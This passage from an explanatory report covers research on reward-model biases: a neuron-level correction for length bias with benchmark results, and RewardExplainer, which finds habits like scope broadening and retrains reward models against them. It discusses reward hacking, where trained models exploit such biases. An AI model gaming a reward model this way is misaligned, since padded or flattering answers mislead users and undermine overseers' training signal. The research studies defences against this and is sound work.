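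General accuracy rose slightly on the benchmark RewardBench, from 88.96% to 89.13% for the reward model GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. But the bias hardly changed. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, while simply subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%.

The length penalty lowered FsfairX's accuracy from 88% to 82% on the easy subset of RM-Bench, where the better answer also has the more attractive style. The neuron method avoided this loss.

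Language models trained with the adjusted scores did slightly better against GPT-4-Turbo in most cases, but their answers were about as long as before. With GRM's scores, for example, the adjustment made Llama 3's average answer 8 characters longer. The method therefore seems safe but weak, at least for length. Popularity claims and off-topic content would probably be harder to handle this way, because detecting them requires interpreting the text, while a program can simply count exclamation marks.

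### Finding unknown biases and training against them

The methods above require developers to decide in advance which properties to correct. *RewardExplainer* instead trains a language model to suggest habits that a reward model might be rewarding. The researchers check each suggestion by adding the habit to a low-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from a high-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the language model to prefer suggestions that pass both checks.

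For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, 43 to 45% of the trained models' suggestions passed every check, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so developers shouldn't retrain a reward model on unchecked suggestions.

To correct a habit, the researchers add it to answers that people rejected, leave the preferred answers unchanged, and train the reward model on these pairs. They report that this makes reward models more robust on tests of reward hacking and largely preserves their general ability to judge answers. One habit that *RewardExplainer* identified is scope broadening, which means adding related material nobody asked for. This is closer to irrelevant content than anything the other two methods target. The method could also reveal a preference for popularity claims, but only if the answers it examines contain such claims.

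Researchers could keep a reward model from learning to penalize popularity claims by adding the same claim to the better answer in half of the training pairs and to the worse answer in the other half. The claim would then not help the model predict which answer is better, so training would push the model toward ignoring it.
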